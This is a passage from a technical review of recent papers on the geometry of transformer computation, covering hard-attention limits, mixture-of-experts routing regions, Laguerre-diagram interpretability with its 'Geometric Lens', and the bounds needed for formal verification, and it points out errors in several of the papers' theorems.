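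Su and Liu also bound the error at a positive temperature t. If the winning score leads every other by at least δ, and every other value vector is within D of the winning one, the attention output differs from the winning value by at most D·(N − 1)·exp(−δ/t). With N = 1,000 positions and t = 1, the lead has to be about 11.5 for the bound to fall below one percent of D. At a lead of 3 the bound is about 50D, which is useless because the error can never exceed D.

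They also prove that the winning position is the same at every temperature, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. But at a positive temperature, the output neither jumps nor bends where the winner changes, so the boundaries between regions no longer correspond to any feature of the function itself. The main text includes no measurements of the winner's lead in a trained model, so it is unclear how often the bound is useful.

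### The shortest-path reading

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, make a stronger claim about the same limit. According to their main theorem, the attention output at position i tends to the maximum over j of Aᵢⱼ + vⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the score and vⱼ the value. This is a tropical matrix product, the update that the Bellman–Ford algorithm uses to find best paths in a graph. They conclude that a transformer with L layers finds the best path of L steps through its tokens. They suggest that this explains chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

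The theorem is wrong as stated. Its proof correctly shows that the output tends to the value at the position with the highest score, but then equates this with the maximum of score plus value. If the scores are 2 and 1 and the values are 0 and 5, the output tends to 0, while the maximum of score plus value is 6.

The difference also changes the result in the paper's own example, a graph with four tokens. The direct step from token 0 to token 3 has weight 5, the route through token 2 has weight 6 + 1 = 7, and the route through token 1 has weight 4 + 4 = 8. The Bellman–Ford update picks the route through token 1. Hard attention at token 3 compares only the weights of the steps that arrive there, which are 5, 1 and 4, without adding up the weights along each path, so it copies from token 0. The result for several layers also uses the same scores in every layer, whereas a transformer computes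 new ones from the updated vectors.

Su and Liu obtain a tropical formula by giving each value the form exp(u/t), with u fixed. As t tends to zero, t times the logarithm of the output then tends to the maximum of score plus u, minus the maximum score. In the example with scores 2 and 1, taking u to be 0 and 5 gives 6 − 2 = 4. This requires positive values that change with the temperature, and they describe it as an auxiliary construction. With ordinary fixed values, the limit is zero and does not depend on the values. The path update therefore applies to layers designed around max-plus operations, such as the Tropical Attention of Hashemi and colleagues, and not to softmax attention. Alpay and Senturk test nothing on a trained model and leave open how close practical models are to their limit.

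### Mixture-of-experts routing

Some language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which make a hard choice among subnetworks. Such a layer replaces one feedforward network with N smaller ones, called experts. A router gives each expert a score that is affine in the layer's input, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. The exact boundaries between the router's choices are therefore flat in that input, at any temperature.

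*Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes these boundaries with tropical polynomials. For k = 1, the regions form a power diagram. For larger k, the router picks the group of k experts with the largest total score. This largest total is a maximum of sums, so it is a tropical polynomial with one monomial for each group. With three experts and k = 2, the router picks {1, 2} where the scores of experts 1 and 2 both exceed that of expert 3. This region is convex, but expert 1 also runs in the region for {1, 3}, and the union of the two regions is generally not convex.

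They bound the number of linear regions by the number of groups times the number of regions that the neurons of one group can create. The theorem assumes ReLU experts whose hyperplanes are in general position. In their example, a layer has five inputs and runs 20 neurons for each token:

| Layer | Experts | Bound on linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 21,700 |
| One expert of 16 active | 20 neurons each | 347,200 |
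| Four experts of 16 active | 5 neurons each | 39,494,000 |

The last figure is 21,700 times 1,820, the number of possible groups of four experts, and no router with five inputs can reach it. The five slopes and the constant in each expert's score define a point in six dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any eight points in six dimensions split into two sets whose convex hulls overlap, so no input gives every expert in one set a higher score than every expert in the other. The smaller set has at most four experts, so some groups of four never win. According to a lemma in the paper, suitable weights can make every group win, but this is true only if there are enough inputs. Language models usually have many more inputs per layer than experts, so this obstacle may not affect them.

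Another limitation does apply to language models. When k is greater than 1, the layer weights the chosen experts by a softmax of their scores, so its output is not affine even where the same experts and neurons stay active. The count then applies to the regions of a simplified layer with constant weights. When k = 1, the single weight is 1, so the description is exact for ReLU experts.

Su and colleagues also derive design rules from the bound, such as splitting experts into smaller ones and keeping one expert always active. A higher bound on the number of regions is weak evidence that a model will perform better, and they don't test any of the rules on a trained model in the main text.

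### Concepts as regions

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that "quantifying the number of regions for expressivity does not by itself yield interpretability". They instead attach a meaning to each region and follow a token's vector as it moves between them.

Ma and Wolfinger start with the unembedding layer. Token j has a weight vector Wⱼ and a bias bⱼ, and its score for a final vector z is Wⱼ·z + bⱼ. The vectors for which token j has the highest score form a cell, and the cells form a power diagram (also called a Laguerre diagram) with sites Wⱼ/2 and weights bⱼ + |Wⱼ|²/4. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one cell and a category as a union of cells, so "pet" contains the cells of "dog", "cat" and others. Each cell is convex, so a hyperplane can separate any two cells. A linear program decides whether a hyperplane can separate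 two categories.

This part is exact for a real language model if z is the vector after the last normalisation. However, the definition makes every vocabulary token a concept. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that a token can have several meanings, as when "dog" is part of "dogma".

#### Separating categories

They first tested whether this definition makes categories easier to separate. They took words for animals, plants, events and cognition from WordNet, a database of word relations, and trained a linear classifier to tell two categories apart. They repeated this 500 times on each of four small open models. They compared this definition with the whitened unembedding vectors of Park and colleagues, which are rescaled to remove correlations between coordinates, and with the final hidden vectors that Xiong uses.

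On Phi-2, a Microsoft model from 2023, the error rate for animals against plants was 11.1 percent with the Laguerre representation, 12.1 percent with whitened vectors and 14.5 percent with hidden vectors. These differences are smaller than the spread between runs, about 5 points. On the other three models, whitened vectors were better for animals against plants. For events against cognition, the Laguerre representation had the lowest error on all four models.

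The formula does not in general support Ma and Wolfinger's attribution of the improvement to the Laguerre weights. Each cell is represented by a lifted point whose height is the squared length of the site minus the weight. Substituting the site and weight above gives |Wⱼ|²/4 − bⱼ − |Wⱼ|²/4 = −bⱼ. Ma and Wolfinger note that most current language models have no output biases, and in those models the height is zero for every token. The classifier then receives only the unembedding vectors divided by two.

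#### Hierarchies

The next experiment is a search for hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog", using a domination score. The score of token j over token j′ is the weight of j minus the weight of j′ minus the squared distance between their sites. According to a theorem in the paper, a positive score means the cell of j contains the cell of j′. This is false because the cells do not overlap. The proof covers only one point, the site of j′. For two tokens with weight vectors (2, 0) and (1, 0) and no biases, the score of the first over the second is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, but their cells are opposite half-planes.

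In a model without biases, the score equals (Wⱼ·Wⱼ′ − |Wⱼ′|²)/2, which is how far token j outscores token j′ at the site of j′. Swapping the two tokens changes only the sign of the difference between their weights, so the token with the longer vector always gets the higher score. In such a model, the method therefore places one word above another exactly when its vector is longer, provided the two are close enough to be related.

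In Phi-2, the score sorted the neighbours of "Dogs" into more specific words, such as "puppy" and "barking", and more general ones, such as "Pets" and "Animals", which distance between sites alone could not do. In a larger test, Ma and Wolfinger compared each category word's average score over the words in its category with its average score over random tokens. Accuracy ranged from 59 to 88 percent on Phi-2 and was above 95 percent for all four categories on Gemma-3-270M. Other results were close to chance, including 56.7 percent for animals on Gemma-2-2B, below the random baseline of 57.9 percent, and 45.2 percent for cognition on Pythia-70M.

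Xiong's rival method mostly scored near 50 percent, but it was at a disadvantage because the list of attributes it needs, such as "has fur", was not public. Ma and Wolfinger instead used principal components, the directions in which the word vectors vary most. The test also counts only words that belong to the category, so it does not show whether "animal" would score lower on the names of plants.

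### The Geometric Lens

To interpret vectors in the middle of a model, Ma and Wolfinger first consider a text with only one token. The token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and attention becomes a linear map. With piecewise-linear activations and no normalisation, the whole transformer is a piecewise-linear function of the token's vector. They can therefore label each region at each layer with the token that the remaining layers would predict from it.

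When the input has several tokens, attention to the other positions moves the vector, possibly into a region with a different label. Ma and Wolfinger describe the computation as a flow through fixed regions, interrupted by these jumps. To read the label of a vector at layer ℓ, their Geometric Lens sets the vector's attention weights to 1 for its own position and 0 for all others from that layer on, runs the rest of the model, and takes the top token.

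This procedure never computes a region, and it runs the original model with its smooth activations and normalisation, so its output does not depend on the piecewise-linear theory. For smooth activations, the theory relies on the existence of ReLU networks that approximate them on a given dataset, but the paper does not build such a network or prove anything about inputs outside the dataset. For RMSNorm, the paper claims that rescaling a vector leaves it in the same region, which fails when neurons have biases. Residual connections cause a further problem, because a layer that adds a function of the normalised vector to the vector itself produces x + Ax/|x|, apart from a constant factor, and a later neuron's boundary in x is then usually curved.

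Ma and Wolfinger compare their method, the Geometric Lens, with two others that need no training. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer vector. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a separate prompt and reads the model's continuation. For the prompt "The capital of France is" on Phi-2, which has 32 layers, Patchscopes gave the model's final answer, the token for "Paris" with a leading space, from about layer 6. The logit lens and the Geometric Lens reached it around layers 24 and 25. Only the Geometric Lens ranked "Paris" without a leading space first, at layers 20 to 25, before switching to the correct form. Ma and Wolfinger take this as a sign that the model finds the fact before the grammatically correct form.

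The main quantitative test uses prompts designed to mislead the model. One example says that Marseille and Lyon have swapped names in a fictional world, and then asks for the city of the Louvre. The correct answer is still Paris, but the models named one of the two misleading cities more than 90 percent of the time. There were about 100 such prompts each for Paris, London and Berlin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three cities, when each lens reads the vector at layer 20:

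| Model | Ordinary output | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0 | 7 | 31 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 25 | 25 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9 | 2 | 26 |

The Geometric Lens was more accurate than the others for every model and city, except for one tie, but its accuracy ranged from 6 percent (London on Gemma-2-9B) to 61 percent (London on Gemma-2-2B). The method has no settings of its own, but the test required choosing a layer. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 after seeing Phi-2's results and used it for all four models, although Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42.

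These results show that a vector at layer 20 often contains enough information to produce the correct city. One simple explanation is that cutting off attention after layer 20 stops the later layers from reading the misleading city names again. The label describes what the model would answer if it stopped reading its context, not what it goes on to compute. Blocking attention only to the misleading sentence would help test this explanation. Ma and Wolfinger leave causal interventions to future work.

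They also present a tool that draws the cells and the path of a vector in two dimensions. The tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector to two numbers and reconstructs it, trained to keep the vector in the same cell. Because the picture depends on this training, its distances and borders are not those of the original space.

The Geometric Lens of Ma and Wolfinger uses little tropical geometry. The maximum of the token scores is a tropical polynomial whose linear regions form the power diagram, but the paper takes this result from computational geometry and from 2019 work by Balestriero and colleagues. Ma and Wolfinger call their direction complementary to the tropical one. Like the polytope lens of Black and colleagues, the Geometric Lens needs only forward passes through the model.

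### Bounds a proof would need

The lens and the limits describe single inputs or simplified models, which is not enough for verification. A proof that uses the hard-attention description would need a lower bound on the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores that holds for every permitted input, at every head and position. Heads that spread their attention over several tokens have no such gap, so the proof has to bound their softmax weights directly. If several tokens can change, the keys are no longer fixed, and the proof also has to bound the products of queries and keys over all combinations of those changes.

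A proof needs a lower bound on the length of the vector being normalised, because RMSNorm can enlarge a small change by a factor of up to √d/|x|, which grows without bound as |x| approaches zero. The error from replacing an activation function with a piecewise-linear one must be small over the whole range of each neuron's input, not only at the points in a dataset. The 0.17 bound for GELU holds everywhere, but the errors can add up across neurons. If 1,000 neurons feed one output with weights of size 0.01, replacing them all with ReLUs can change that output by 1.7. The proof must also account for the remaining layers, which can amplify these errors.

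The unembedding layer is easy to verify. Suppose a proof shows that every permitted input leads to a final vector within distance r of some point z. Token j is then certain to have the highest logit if, for each rival i, its logit at z exceeds i's by more than r·|Wⱼ − Wᵢ|. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes 49,999 simple comparisons. It is harder to find a small enough r for a full language model. Existing verifiers have handled small vision transformers and a single attention layer of GPT-2.
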